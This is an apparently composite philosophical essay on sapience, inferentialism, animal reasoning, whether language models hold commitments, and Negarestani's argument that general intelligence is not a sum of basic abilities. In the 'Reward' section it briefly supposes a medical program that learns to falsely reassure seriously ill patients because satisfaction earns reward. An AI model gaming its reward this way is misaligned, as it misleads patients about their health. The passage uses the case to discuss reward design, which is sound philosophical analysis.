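| John says that the tie is green | It is green, so it is coloured and not blue | Yes, because he is usually right about colours |
| The colleague mentions the lamps | The same | Not unless he can answer her |
| John says that it looks green | Nothing about its real colour | There is no claim about the colour to justify |
| John says at the door that it is blue | It is blue, so it is not green | Yes, because he is looking in daylight |

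John's first claim commits him to everything that follows from it, even consequences he hasn't thought of. If the customer needs a blue tie for a uniform, John is committed to this tie being wrong for it, even if he has never heard of the uniform. The customer may also repeat the claim to his wife and, if she doubts it, refer her to John. So both entitlement to the claim and the job of defending it can pass from one speaker to another.

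There is no official score. If the customer did not hear the colleague's remark, he will still treat John as entitled to say that the tie is green, but the colleague will not. They can settle the difference only by giving each other more reasons.

When John says that the tie looks green, he is still disposed to call it green, but he withholds his endorsement of that claim. Brandom takes this to show that people must be able to say how things are before they can say how things look, because nobody can withhold a claim they don't know how to make. A parrot could learn to squawk "It looks green" under electric light without withholding any claim.

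### Animals that seem to reason

Apes and crows do much more than make the right noise at the right time. Crows and some parrots can learn to choose pairs by whether the two items match. When shown two circles, they choose a pair of squares over a square and a triangle, although neither pair contains a circle. To do this, they must respond to the relation between the shapes, not just the shapes themselves.

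The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that animals can also make something close to an inference. Suppose an animal has learned that gazelles don't drink when a lion is at the water hole. If it sees gazelles drinking, it can act on the fact that there is no lion. Bermúdez thinks the animal can do this without words, or even an idea of negation, since it could treat "the lion is there" and "the lion is elsewhere" as two contrary situations. But he agrees with the rationalists that language is necessary for thinking about one's own thoughts, such as when asking whether the evidence for a belief is good.

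In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley argues that animals can have reasons of their own without having concepts in the full sense. Someone with full conceptual abilities can recombine the parts of any thought. If she can think that the bowl is empty and that the river is deep, she can also think that the river is empty, whether or not this is any use to her. Hurley thinks acting for a reason takes much less. An animal that salivates where its food usually arrives will go on salivating even if this causes the food to be withheld, so it is not salivating in order to get the food. But an animal that tries one way of getting food, fails and tries another has an end, can combine that end with different means, and can make mistakes in pursuing it.

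The chimpanzee Sheba, one of Hurley's examples, shows how limited such reasons can be. The psychologist Sarah Boysen taught Sheba to use numerals, then had her point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the other. Pointing to the smaller amount would have earned her more sweets, but she kept pointing to the larger one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba pointed to the smaller number. Hurley describes this kind of ability as an island of practical rationality, because the animal can act on a reason in some situations but can't use the same reason in similar ones.

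A rationalist can accept all of this and reply that the word "reason" has two senses. Sheba's behaviour makes sense given what she wants, and we can explain it that way. But nobody can ask her to justify her choice, and she can't use "the smaller number gets me more" to support or criticise anything else. She therefore has no commitments of the kind John has.

That reply defends the definition of sapience, but Hurley doesn't claim that Sheba meets it. She objects that philosophers often recognise only two kinds of creature, those that merely respond to a stimulus and those that have full conceptual thought. She seems to be right, since a category that includes both Sheba and rusting iron leaves out nearly everything of interest about Sheba. Kim Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley about the middle ground but doubts that everyday notions such as belief and intention are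 the right ones for describing it.

People who lose their language are another difficult case for the rationalists. Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied patients whose strokes had left them with almost no grammar, and found that some could still do complicated arithmetic and work out what another person believed. So people can evidently still reason without much of the language system. But these patients had spoken for decades before their strokes, and Sellars's claim is about how people acquire concepts. Evidence against it would have to come from someone who could do the same without ever having had a language, spoken or signed.

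### Whether the line is gradual

Children become sapient gradually. A two-year-old may know that red things aren't green but not that scarlet things are red. She may say "sorry" correctly long before she understands what she is apologising for. Sapience must also have evolved gradually, so it would presumably be hard to say whether some of our ancestors made claims. Critics infer that sapience is the far end of a scale, and that apes and crows are some way along it.

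The rationalists deny that this follows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars agreed with Kant that sensing and thinking do not lie on one continuum. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, also distinguishes the question of what counts as understanding from the question of how particular creatures come to understand. Similarly, a child learns chess gradually, and at some stages it is unclear whether she is playing or just moving pieces about, but playing chess still differs in kind from moving pieces.

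The comparison shows that a gradual route can lead to a difference in kind, but not that everything about sapience is all or nothing. On Brandom's own account, grasping a concept means mastering what follows from it and what counts against it, and people do so to different degrees. A chemist understands "acid" better than most of us. Whether others hold a speaker to her words might be closer to all or nothing, but parents treat a toddler as partly answerable for what she says and expect more of her each year.

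### Could a language model be sapient?

Unlike the parrot, a language model trained only on text has never responded to a red thing, but it can generate sentences stating that scarlet things are red, that red things are not green and that a red traffic light means stop. If grasping a concept means only mastering its role in reasoning, the model seems to have the concept of red, which the parrot lacks. In *Sapience without Sentience*, the philosopher Ryan Simonelli defends this kind of approach to language models, known as inferentialism, which allows that a system might be sapient without feeling anything.

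Brandom's theory leaves room for a reasoner without feelings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, he says that functionalism, which explains mental states by what they do, is more promising for states such as belief than for pains or sensations of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* credits Sellars with giving the first explicit functionalist account of thoughts and with recognizing early that sensory consciousness was a separate and harder problem. Similarly, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls for more caution in attributing felt experience to language models than in attributing beliefs and desires.

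But the same theory creates a difficulty for a model trained only on text. Brandom holds that a language needs moves from the world into words, such as "That's red", and that moves from words to words would be "empty" without them. Defenders of the model can reply that people blind from birth talk sensibly about red by relying on what sighted people observe. The requirement may therefore apply to a community's language as a whole and not to each speaker. Many current models also accept images, though they misread some.

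The more serious objection is that a language model does not commit itself to anything. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that models produce candidate moves in the game of giving reasons and that humans decide what standing those moves have. To take part, a speaker has to keep score of others and answer to their scorekeeping. The *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* likewise calls a model's output simulated assertion, and concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone can't make a system a participant.

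In a 2024 Canadian case, for example, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about refunds for travel after a death in the family. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him. In Brandom's terms, the commitment was the airline's, even though the chatbot produced the sentence. Press officers also speak for their employers, but a press officer who lies can lose her colleagues' trust and her job, whereas it is not obvious what would count as a loss for the chatbot.

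In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tried to test a model's commitments directly. He asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and read its short answer as a set of commitments. He then pressed it by making it discuss the question in more morally loaded terms and by telling it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. Muhammad concludes that models are tools within our space of reasons and not yet clearly participants in it.

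This is one answer from one model, and people often fail the same test. A politician who drops a promise without admitting it has still made the promise, which is why her opponents can criticise her. Failing to honour a commitment is therefore different from having none. Even a model that withdrew its claims perfectly would not have proved that it had commitments, because a critic could say that it was simulating withdrawal too.

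Some philosophers deny that a model's sentences have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. The argument is valid, but inferentialists reject its first premise because they think words get their meaning from how a community uses them in reasoning. Tanner Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats the answer as relative to a framework. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Better test results would not settle such disagreements.

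Today's leading models meet one inferentialist standard better than the other. Judged by whether they can say what follows from a claim and what counts against it, they know a great deal about many concepts, though they sometimes reason badly. They fall short on answerability, at least as people now treat them. Part of the reason is social and could change. If people began to hold a particular system to what it had said last month, and the system kept track of this and corrected itself, Brandom's theory would make it hard to insist that the system was only simulating commitment. On his view, commitment is a status that people acquire in a practice of holding one another to account, not a hidden fact about what goes on inside them.

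### Whether general intelligence needs feeling

In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) rejects the idea that feelings are unnecessary for intelligence. He traces this idea to characters such as Tik-Tok, the clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books, who thinks, speaks and acts but feels nothing. He argues that what he calls qualitative states, which include emotions, bodily sensations, and pleasure and displeasure, serve two functions in human general intelligence.

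One role of sentience is to give thoughts a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter. The man in Searle's Chinese Room shuffles symbols that mean something only to the people outside, but a thirsty person doesn't need anyone else to tell her what water is for. The other role is control. A creature that experiences the world from its own point of view can direct its own actions and take credit for them. Tik-Tok, the clockwork man in the Oz books, can't act unless someone winds him up.

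Kyambadde wants engineers to reproduce both jobs and proposes a principle for each. The Analog Principle concerns how an agent's sensory states get their meaning from the world. The Internal Model Principle, taken from control theory, concerns how a system can use a model to control what it does. He sketches a simple artificial agent built on the two principles and argues that it acts intentionally.

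However, Kyambadde allows that human felt experience may depend on our biochemistry, and that a machine could have states of another form that serve the same functions. His conclusion is therefore weaker than his opposition to Tik-Tok suggests. If unfelt states could serve both functions, general intelligence would require states that work like feelings, but not feelings themselves. To show that it requires feelings, he would need a further argument that only felt states can serve these functions, which some biological views of consciousness might supply.

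The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who, after damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, did well on intelligence tests and could discuss a decision sensibly, but ruined their working and private lives with bad choices. Damasio thought they had lost the bodily feelings that steer healthy people away from bad options, though other researchers dispute that explanation. If he is right, these patients were still sapient, since they could make claims and defend them, but they were worse at coping with everyday life. Kyambadde's thesis would then be more plausible for general intelligence than for sapience. Sellars could accept this too, since he allowed that sensations might be a cause of our having concepts without being part of what concepts are.

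### What each property matters for morally

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky define sentience as the capacity for felt experience, such as pain, and sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. They describe a common view that many animals have some moral status because they are sentient, but that humans have a higher status because only they are sapient. This notion of sapience is broader than Brandom's, and Sheba might be sapient to some degree in this sense.

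Sentience in this sense matters because a creature that can suffer has a welfare that others can damage. Kicking a dog for fun is wrong because of what it does to the dog, even though the dog cannot give reasons. Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), argues that people should take proportionate precautions whenever there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient. He also warns that language models' statements about their feelings are poor evidence, because the models were trained on text written by people who have feelings.

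Sapience is more closely tied to responsibility than sentience is. We don't hold dogs to contracts, because they cannot understand the terms or make promises. Many philosophers in Kant's tradition also treat the ability to act on reasons as the mark of a person, who has rights and duties as well as a welfare.

Infants are the standard objection to ranking creatures this way. A newborn can't give reasons, and neither can some people with severe cognitive disabilities, yet most of us don't think they matter less than other people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention two ways philosophers have tried to deal with this. One is to say that infants belong to a kind that is normally sapient, and the other is to base their status on their relations to other people. On either view, sapience in the individual can't be the only thing that gives someone full moral status.

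In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) connects conversation with moral standing. He argues that cooperative speakers show their listeners respect by caring about getting things right for them, and that we owe respect in return to anyone who shows us such respect. He maintains that we don't owe language models this respect, and infers that they are not cooperative speakers. This inference is persuasive only to someone already sure that we owe them none. Someone more confident that a model was cooperating than that it deserved no respect could instead conclude that we owe it respect.

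In a sapient being that felt nothing, the two kinds of moral claim would be completely separate. It could not suffer, so switching it off would not be cruel unless it had interests that did not depend on feeling. Punishing it might seem pointless for the same reason. But people also hold one another to account in milder ways. If John keeps getting colours wrong, his customers will stop taking his word for them, and he will have to earn back the right to be believed. A being that felt no distress about this could still lose and regain that right.

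## The argument that general intelligence is not a sum of basic abilities

Someone may accept that sapience differs in kind from what parrots and thermostats do, and still hope to build it from simpler abilities. Such a person would give a machine perception, memory, prediction and problem solving, improve each of them, and expect it to start judging and reasoning at some point. Negarestani, in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, argues that this wouldn't work. His book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) develops the argument at length. It has three premises and a conclusion:

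1. Basic intelligent behaviours, such as recognising patterns and solving set problems, are common in nature.
2. General intelligence includes making judgements, revising oneself and acting on objective knowledge.
3. These abilities differ from basic intelligent behaviours in kind, and not only in amount.
4. Therefore nobody can produce general intelligence just by collecting basic intelligent behaviours.

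Few people would dispute the first premise. Slime moulds, which have no brain, can find a short route through a maze. In an interview with his editor (Negarestani and Mackay, *Reengineering Philosophy*), Negarestani adds that algorithms can now reproduce many processes people once thought unique to humans.

The second premise is partly a definition. Negarestani's list also includes weighing values, negotiating, persuading, threatening and plotting. He takes AGI to have at least all the capacities of a human agent, and humans do these things, so the premise is hard to reject for AGI, though easier to reject for general intelligence as such. By Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only success in many environments, a creature could be very intelligent without ever making a judgement.

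The third premise is the controversial one. Negarestani argues for it on the grounds that adding more learning algorithms does not produce criteria for what counts as knowledge, or systematic ways of appraising and revising it. Suppose five programs predict whether it will rain tomorrow. A sixth may improve the average forecast, and a seventh may learn which of the six is most accurate in each season. But none of them addresses whether drizzle should count as rain, or whether forecasts of how much rain will fall would be more useful to farmers. Those questions are about the standard that the programs are designed to meet. Agreement on the weights would solve the weighting problem for AGI scorecards, but Negarestani would still object to the total.

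As it stands, the argument has a gap, because things of one kind can add up to something of another kind, as grains of sand add up to a dune. To reach his conclusion, Negarestani also needs to claim that judgement depends on how a mind's processes are organised, which a mere collection does not specify. He makes this claim in his conversation with Mackay, where he says that what matters is how the processes are "qualitatively integrated". But his opponents also want to integrate the basic abilities they collect, as he acknowledges when he describes their approach, which he calls hard parochialism. The disagreement is therefore about what kind of organisation a mind needs and where it comes from.

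Negarestani describes the mind as a hierarchy of functions, each level of which needs its own models and methods. He doesn't think a single special ingredient would supply general intelligence, and he denies that there will ever be a "master key". He therefore rejects both mechanistic unity and the view that general intelligence is a mere collection of abilities. His own view is closer to constitutive unity, since he holds that a judgement gets its identity only from its links with other judgements.

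### Sums and constructions

An arch consists only of stones, but it is more than their sum because the stones hold one another up. A pile of stones isn't an arch, however many it contains. Masons can still build an arch out of stones, usually by laying them over a wooden frame and removing the frame once the last stone is in place.

The claim that general intelligence is not a mere sum of basic abilities is easy to confuse with the claim that it cannot be built from them. The first means that an agent could have all the basic abilities and still lack general intelligence. The second is much stronger. It means that no way of arranging, training or developing things that have only basic abilities would ever produce general intelligence, which would imply that it either was always there or came from somewhere else.

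Negarestani makes only the first claim. In an e-flux essay, he argues that if we can identify the capacities that make up thinking and the mechanisms that make them possible, we already have a rough plan for reproducing thought in something other than a human being. He even regards the attempt as part of our duty as thinking beings. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that machines can never think.

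### Kant's three syntheses

Negarestani takes his model of the organisation from Immanuel Kant, who asked in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) what a mind must do to know anything about objects. Part of his answer was that it must combine what the senses deliver, in three ways that he called syntheses. Suppose someone watches a dog run behind a fence with gaps between the boards.

| Synthesis | What the mind does | Watching the dog |
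|---|---|---|
| Apprehension | Separates impressions and gives them places in space and time | There is a black patch at one gap and a brown patch at the next |
| Reproduction | Keeps earlier impressions available and joins them to later ones | The patches form a steady image that moves from left to right |
| Recognition | Treats earlier and later impressions as belonging to one object, under a concept | The patches are all parts of one dog |

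A camera with a good memory could perhaps do something like the first two. The third requires a concept, which Kant thought of as a rule. The concept of a dog determines which patches belong together, what should appear at the next gap, and what would show that the watcher was mistaken, such as two heads appearing at once.

Negarestani compares the three syntheses to making a toy robot out of Lego. The blocks, with their shapes and colours, correspond to the images that the first two syntheses produce. The picture of the finished robot corresponds to the concept. The picture determines which blocks to use and how they fit together, and a grey block counts as an arm only in relation to it. The blocks matter too, because the wrong ones would not make the robot even with the picture.

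Printing the picture on another block wouldn't help, because the builder would still need to know how that block related to the rest. A block explaining this would raise the same question. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in an 1895 story. Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion by adding the rule of inference to the premises, but the tortoise then asks for another rule connecting the longer set of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end.

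The Lego example shows that a rule has a different role from the things it organises, but the rule could still be one of the mind's parts. Lego instructions are themselves a sheet of paper in the box, and a computer stores its programs in the same memory as its data. An engineer could accept everything Kant says about concepts and conclude that a mind needs a part that works as a rule for the others. The example also assumes a builder who understands the picture. If understanding the picture already means applying a concept, the example describes recognition without explaining it.

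Kant also thought that the three syntheses had to take place in one subject, who could think of all the impressions as hers. William James later gave an example of what goes wrong otherwise. If twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the sentence, however closely they stand together. Likewise, if one person sees only the dog's head and another only its tail, neither has seen a whole dog. But they could work it out by telling each other what they saw, and Negarestani adds this kind of communication to Kant's account.

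### Kanzi

He makes the addition with a toy model, by which he means one simple enough to take apart and see its assumptions. The model is an imaginary automaton called Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned an artificial language. According to Moynihan's *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), the real Kanzi once signed for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and then made himself a dessert.

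Negarestani's automaton, described in a chapter that Urbanomic excerpted as *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, starts with four features. It has recurring goals that drive it as hunger and thirst drive an animal. Its wiring connects simple processing modules to a shared workspace that guides its behaviour. It combines information from its sensors, so it can use hearing to settle what sight leaves unclear. Its memory reconstructs past impressions as well as storing them.

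With these features, Kanzi develops a point of view in space and time. It can tell one item from another and keep track of where and when each appeared. It also forms associations, so it may come to expect a loud noise after a flash. But it can't yet ask whether the flash causes the noise or only tends to come before it.

In a later chapter with the same main title, *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, Negarestani places Kanzi in a community of similar automata, which interact because doing so helps them reach their goals. He also gives Kanzi devices for making sounds. He considers the community indispensable, though a medium other than sound might also work.

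Language then develops within the community. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the rules of language grow out of dialogue between speakers. Kanzi becomes what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a concept-having intelligence of low degree, or CHILD. By the end it toasts a marshmallow over a fire it has made, and it can think about an objective world and about time in general.

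Negarestani accepts that general intelligence can be built from parts, if this means that it can develop from simple beginnings. Kanzi starts with no ability that a rat lacks, and Negarestani says the model leads step by step from an intelligence without concepts to one that has them. His argument never required him to deny that such development is possible.

He doesn't accept that the whole is a sum of Kanzi's abilities, because Kanzi's thinking also requires a community, which a list of everything it can do by itself would leave out. On his view, a solitary Kanzi with sharper sensors, a bigger memory and faster wiring would only form more associations. Similarly, better paper and ink can't turn a printed slip into money without a system of people and banks that accept it. Money is still not mysterious, because that system consists of people doing fairly ordinary things.

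Negarestani also chooses the parts with the whole in view. He describes the lower capacities "from above", starting with our own thinking and asking what it requires. When he calls Kanzi's early states a kind of awareness, he is using a word that comes from describing creatures that can talk about what they are aware of. He thinks this circularity is harmless as long as we remember where the word comes from. That seems right, but the circularity concerns how we find out which parts matter, not how thinkers arise, since evolution produced them without a description of a finished thinker.

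A more serious problem is that the model doesn't show how Kanzi gets from useful signals to claims. A review of the book, Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), lists how normative judgements emerge among the questions the book leaves open. Research on vervet monkeys shows how hard this step is to locate. When Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recordings of one monkey's calls when nothing was there, the other monkeys gradually stopped responding to that monkey's calls. They were keeping track of who was reliable, which is part of what Brandom's scorekeepers do. But as far as anyone knows, they didn't ask the caller for reasons. Getting from this to conversation requires what Negarestani calls a change in kind, which his toy model assumes without explaining. Kanzi is therefore poor evidence either for or against the view that general intelligence can be built from below.

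### Brandom and the irrelevant property

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Robert Brandom asks more exactly whether the ability to use language consists entirely of simpler abilities exercised in the right order. Long division does: anyone who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers can do it by following a procedure for when to do each. For language, there would have to be a set of abilities, each of which a creature without language could have, and an algorithm for exercising them, such that anything that followed the algorithm would thereby be using language. Without the restriction to abilities that non-speakers could have, the answer would be trivially yes, because the set could contain just the ability to speak.

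He thinks the answer is probably no, because a speaker can't have beliefs at all unless she can adjust them when she learns something new. As Fodor's point about the milk in the fridge showed, nearly any fact can bear on nearly any belief, given the right background. So she can't determine in advance which of her beliefs a new fact might affect.

Language makes this much harder, because it lets people define new properties without limit. Three yes/no properties, such as red, round and near, give eight possible combinations, and the words "and", "or" and "not" are enough to define 256 properties by selecting among those combinations. With five yes/no properties, the same words can define more than four billion. Speakers can also define properties by relating anything to anything else. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, which meant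 he could change every particle in the universe by turning the refrigerator off.

Nearly all such properties are irrelevant to whatever a speaker is thinking about, but she can't rule them out permanently. Being the same colour as the mayor's car usually doesn't matter, but it does to a detective looking for a car that a witness mistook for the mayor's. She also can't check every property for relevance, because she would never finish, so she has to ignore the right ones in the right circumstances.

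According to Brandom, non-speakers don't have this ability to ignore properties. A rat responds to the limited range of properties that evolution and experience have prepared it for. It has never had access to the property of being a fridgeon, so it isn't ignoring that property. If updating beliefs requires the ability to ignore, and only speakers have that ability, then neither updating beliefs nor speaking can be broken down the way long division can.

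The doubtful step is the contrast with the rat. People have the words to define fridgeons, but hardly anyone had thought of them before reading Fodor. Perhaps most people don't ignore such properties any more than the rat does, and the same processes of attention and memory bring a few candidates to mind in both cases. People would then need some way of coming up with relevant properties. This ability is hard to explain, but it might develop from something that creatures without language have.

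Brandom's conclusion also leaves open whether a machine could become a speaker. He distinguishes following an algorithm from going through a course of training, in which a teacher responds to what the learner does and the learner's abilities change. Children learn to talk through training, which corresponds to the wooden frame in the arch comparison. So even if no algorithm can assemble speech from simpler abilities, training can still lead a creature without language to speak.

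Language models are a problem for Brandom's distinction. Developers train them, but a computer then produces each answer by following an algorithm whose steps are mostly multiplications and additions, which a pocket calculator can do. If a trained model is really using language, then language use does break down into things that non-speakers can do, and Brandom was wrong to doubt it. The training would simply have been a way to find the algorithm. A defender of Brandom's argument can reply that the model doesn't make claims, because it isn't answerable for what it produces. But that reply depends on answerability, and no longer on the problem of relevance. Models pick out the relevant facts in a long conversation fairly well, though they make mistakes, and nobody wrote them a rule for it.

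### Additive and transformative reason

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Matthew Boyle (2016) questions a premise of the summing view, that humans and other animals share the same basic abilities. On an additive theory, people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and they can also reflect on their perceptions and desires. Boyle defends a transformative theory, on which being rational changes what it is to perceive and to want.

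Suppose a woman and her dog both smell smoke. An additive theorist would say that the same thing happens in both, and that the woman can then think about it. A transformative theorist would say that the woman's perception is already a different kind of state from the dog's, because she can give it as a reason for believing something is burning, or discount it because the neighbours are having a barbecue.

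Boyle argues that additive theories face two difficulties, interaction and unity, which resemble the old objections to Descartes' view that mind and body are separate substances. First, if the smell merely causes the woman to believe something, as a blow to the head might, her reasoning has nothing to assess. Second, if an animal does the smelling and a separate power does the thinking, an additive theorist has to explain why they are one person and not a thinker attached to an animal.

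The worry about interaction is less damaging than it looks. A judge can also draw conclusions from a footprint, which doesn't claim anything, because she knows how people leave footprints. The woman could likewise reason from the fact that she is having a certain sensation. Boyle can reply that the woman usually just smells smoke, without reasoning about her sensations, and that is true to experience. But it is not clear how much a description of ordinary experience can tell us about whether her state and the dog's are of the same kind.

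Visual illusions such as Fodor's two lines also seem to favour the additive view, because what people know doesn't change what they see. A transformative theorist can accept that humans and apes share the same visual mechanisms but hold that the resulting state plays a different role in humans, who can say that the lines only *look* unequal. The two theories then disagree more about whether a state's role in reasoning is part of what makes it a perception than about how vision works.

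If Boyle is right, the third premise gains support, because even the parts of a rational mind would differ from their counterparts in other animals. It would also be unclear what AGI scorecards measure, since a person and a machine might both get full marks for vision by exercising different abilities. But the transformative view is compatible with building reason from simpler abilities, which might be needed to produce a rational mind even if they don't survive in it unchanged.

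### Evolution and organisation

The most obvious objection is that evolution built reason from simpler parts. Our distant ancestors had no language, each generation differed only slightly from the one before, and nothing was added from outside. If small changes in basic abilities led to humans, basic abilities must be enough for general intelligence.

This objection doesn't refute any of the three premises as Negarestani means them. It applies to the claim that general intelligence cannot be built from below, which he doesn't make. In a chapter excerpted by Urbanomic as *An Outside View of Ourselves as Experimental AGI*, he says that we need to find out how natural and social evolution made language possible. Evolution also does more than add abilities together. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of them could fly, but better insulation alone would never have produced flight,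 which required the feathers to become part of a wing.

The objection rules out reading the third premise to mean that a difference in kind leaves no room for intermediate cases. But as the comparison with learning chess showed, a difference in kind can allow for them.

A second objection is that organisation among parts is still composition. An engine consists of its parts and the way they fit together, and a box of engine parts won't drive a car. According to this objection, Negarestani has refuted a view that no engineer holds, because the conclusion follows from the premises only if "collecting" means putting things in a pile.

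This objection largely succeeds. The claim that general intelligence is not a mere sum has little force against anyone who designs an architecture for a mind. It still counts against treating a high total as general intelligence, and against expecting judgement to appear once every basic ability is strong enough. Rationalists can also reply that a belief, unlike a piston, can't exist apart from the whole it belongs to. But the same is true of the moves in baseball, and the game still consists of people running, throwing and hitting according to rules. Negarestani's distinctive claim is therefore that general intelligence needs a particular organisation, in which agents hold themselves and one another to standards they can also revise.

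### Reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that the abilities that make up intelligence all develop in the service of one goal. They work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it. Their example is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To get enough nuts through the year, it needs perception to find them, movement to collect them, memory to recover the ones it hides, and some social skill to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in this way, though they don't guarantee how quickly.

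Silver and colleagues agree with Negarestani that building abilities separately and then joining them is not the way to general intelligence. They would reject the third premise, however. If judging and revising oneself are further ways of getting reward, they are more complex than hiding nuts but not different in kind.

Moynihan reports that *Intelligence and Spirit* responds to this kind of view by maintaining that having a mind involves more than the drive to collect as much reward as possible. He contrasts intelligence as the power to be correct with intelligence as mere power. A system can have the second without the first. Suppose a medical program earns reward whenever a patient says she is satisfied with its advice. If patients prefer reassurance, the program will learn to reassure even those who are seriously ill, earning reward while being wrong about their health.

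Silver and colleagues could answer that this is a badly chosen reward. If the program were rewarded for patients' health ten years later, it would not be rewarded for false reassurance. This reply is good but incomplete, because someone had to notice that the first reward was wrong, and the program had no reason to. Revising oneself, in Negarestani's sense, includes asking whether one's goals are worth having. A defender of reward might say that people who give up a goal are pursuing some other reward. But a suitable reward can be found for any behaviour. If every action earns zero, for instance, every way of acting earns the maximum. Unless the reward is specified in advance, the hypothesis can't be wrong and therefore explains nothing.

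Like the squirrel, Kanzi begins with built-in needs, and it joins a community because doing so makes it more likely to meet them. A reinforcement learner might likewise learn to give reasons if the people around it ignored it whenever it couldn't justify itself. Reward would explain how it learned to do this, while those people would supply the standards for good reasons. Negarestani could accept this account of how reasoning begins, as long as it wasn't also taken to explain what makes reasons good.

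### Language models and mathematics

In their first and longest phase of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. Most people consider prediction a basic ability. Yet, as Gowers observed, language models can now find proofs of difficult statements, and mathematics at that level involves trying an approach, noticing that a step fails and abandoning the approach. According to this objection, the third premise is false because enough prediction has turned into judgement.

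This evidence counts against a forecast Negarestani made. In his talk, he warned that when researchers turn a locally successful method, such as the statistical methods of machine learning, into a model of the whole mind, progress will eventually stop. Developers have since taken large statistical models much further than that warning suggests, without adding a component for judgement. Prediction alone doesn't account for all of this progress, because developers also added other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. But those methods are learning algorithms too, and in his view accumulating learning algorithms would not produce systematic revision.

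He also doubted statistical methods in particular because they do not explain causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell whether holding the needle still would prevent the storm. This objection holds for a system that has only barometer readings and weather records. But a language model's training text also contains explanations of how barometers work, and a model can learn to use those explanations to answer questions about needles and storms.

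That reply on behalf of the models suggests a better defence of Negarestani's argument. Basic abilities are those a creature could have without language, and predicting human text is hardly one of them. The text records centuries of people making claims, correcting one another and writing proofs, so a model trained on it starts from the products of judgement. Its success therefore doesn't show that perceiving, remembering and predicting add up to judgement by themselves. To test that, researchers would have to train a system, or a group of them, without human language and see whether they began to ask one another for reasons.

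Human children would fare no better under that restriction, since they too learn to reason from people who already do, yet few would call their judgement second-hand. Negarestani can hardly object to learning from a community, since he made it the condition of Kanzi's thinking. He can say that language models have taken Kanzi's steps in an unusual order, acquiring a command of language without first having needs, a body or a position in space and time. In Negarestani's account, the earlier stages are necessary for the later ones. If today's language models really judge and revise, some of those stages were features of the human route to general intelligence and not requirements for reaching it.

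## The charge that AGI sceptics and proponents share a parochial picture of the human

If language models can reason without ever having had needs or a body, then needs and a body are part of how humans came to reason, not requirements for reasoning. Insisting on them would be parochialism, which means mistaking local and accidental features of human minds for features of mind as such. Negarestani accuses both sides in the dispute over AGI of this mistake. In his talk, he describes sceptics who think no machine could have general intelligence and many of the people who hope to build one as "two faces of the same coin". In *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani (2018) discusses the charge in part of the second chapter and devotes a later chapter to its main illustration, which comes from the history of physics.

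### One picture of the human, used in two ways

He begins by asking whether AGI should resemble humans or differ from them. The answer depends on what "human" means, and he thinks both camps define it narrowly, as having a certain biological make-up or experiencing the world in the particular way people happen to experience it now.

Sceptics, he says, inflate this picture by making it the standard for every mind. If thinking requires living neurons or human feelings, no machine can think, however well it argues. In conversation with Negarestani, Mackay brought up writers who believe that real intelligence would need sexuality or a similar drive. Negarestani answered "Grow up!" He said people can't yet explain what their own emotions are, so they are turning their ignorance into a vague demand on the machine.

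Proponents deflate the same picture. The talk doesn't explain how, but the reasoning is presumably that if biology and inner life are what set humans apart, and a machine can do without both, what remains is behaviour that humans share with much of nature, such as finding patterns, making predictions and solving problems. General intelligence would then be a large enough amount of such behaviour.

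| | Sceptics | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| What they take the human to be | A biological make-up or a local form of experience | The same |
| What they do with this picture | Inflate it into the standard for all minds | Deflate it to behaviour that is common in nature |
| The concept of general intelligence they end up with | Too thick for any machine to satisfy | Too thin to classify anything |

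A definition of swimming could also be too narrow or too broad. One that required fins would exclude every human swimmer, and one that covered any movement through water would include driftwood. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), Negarestani complains in his book that on a sufficiently thin view of mind, even a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese could have a mind.

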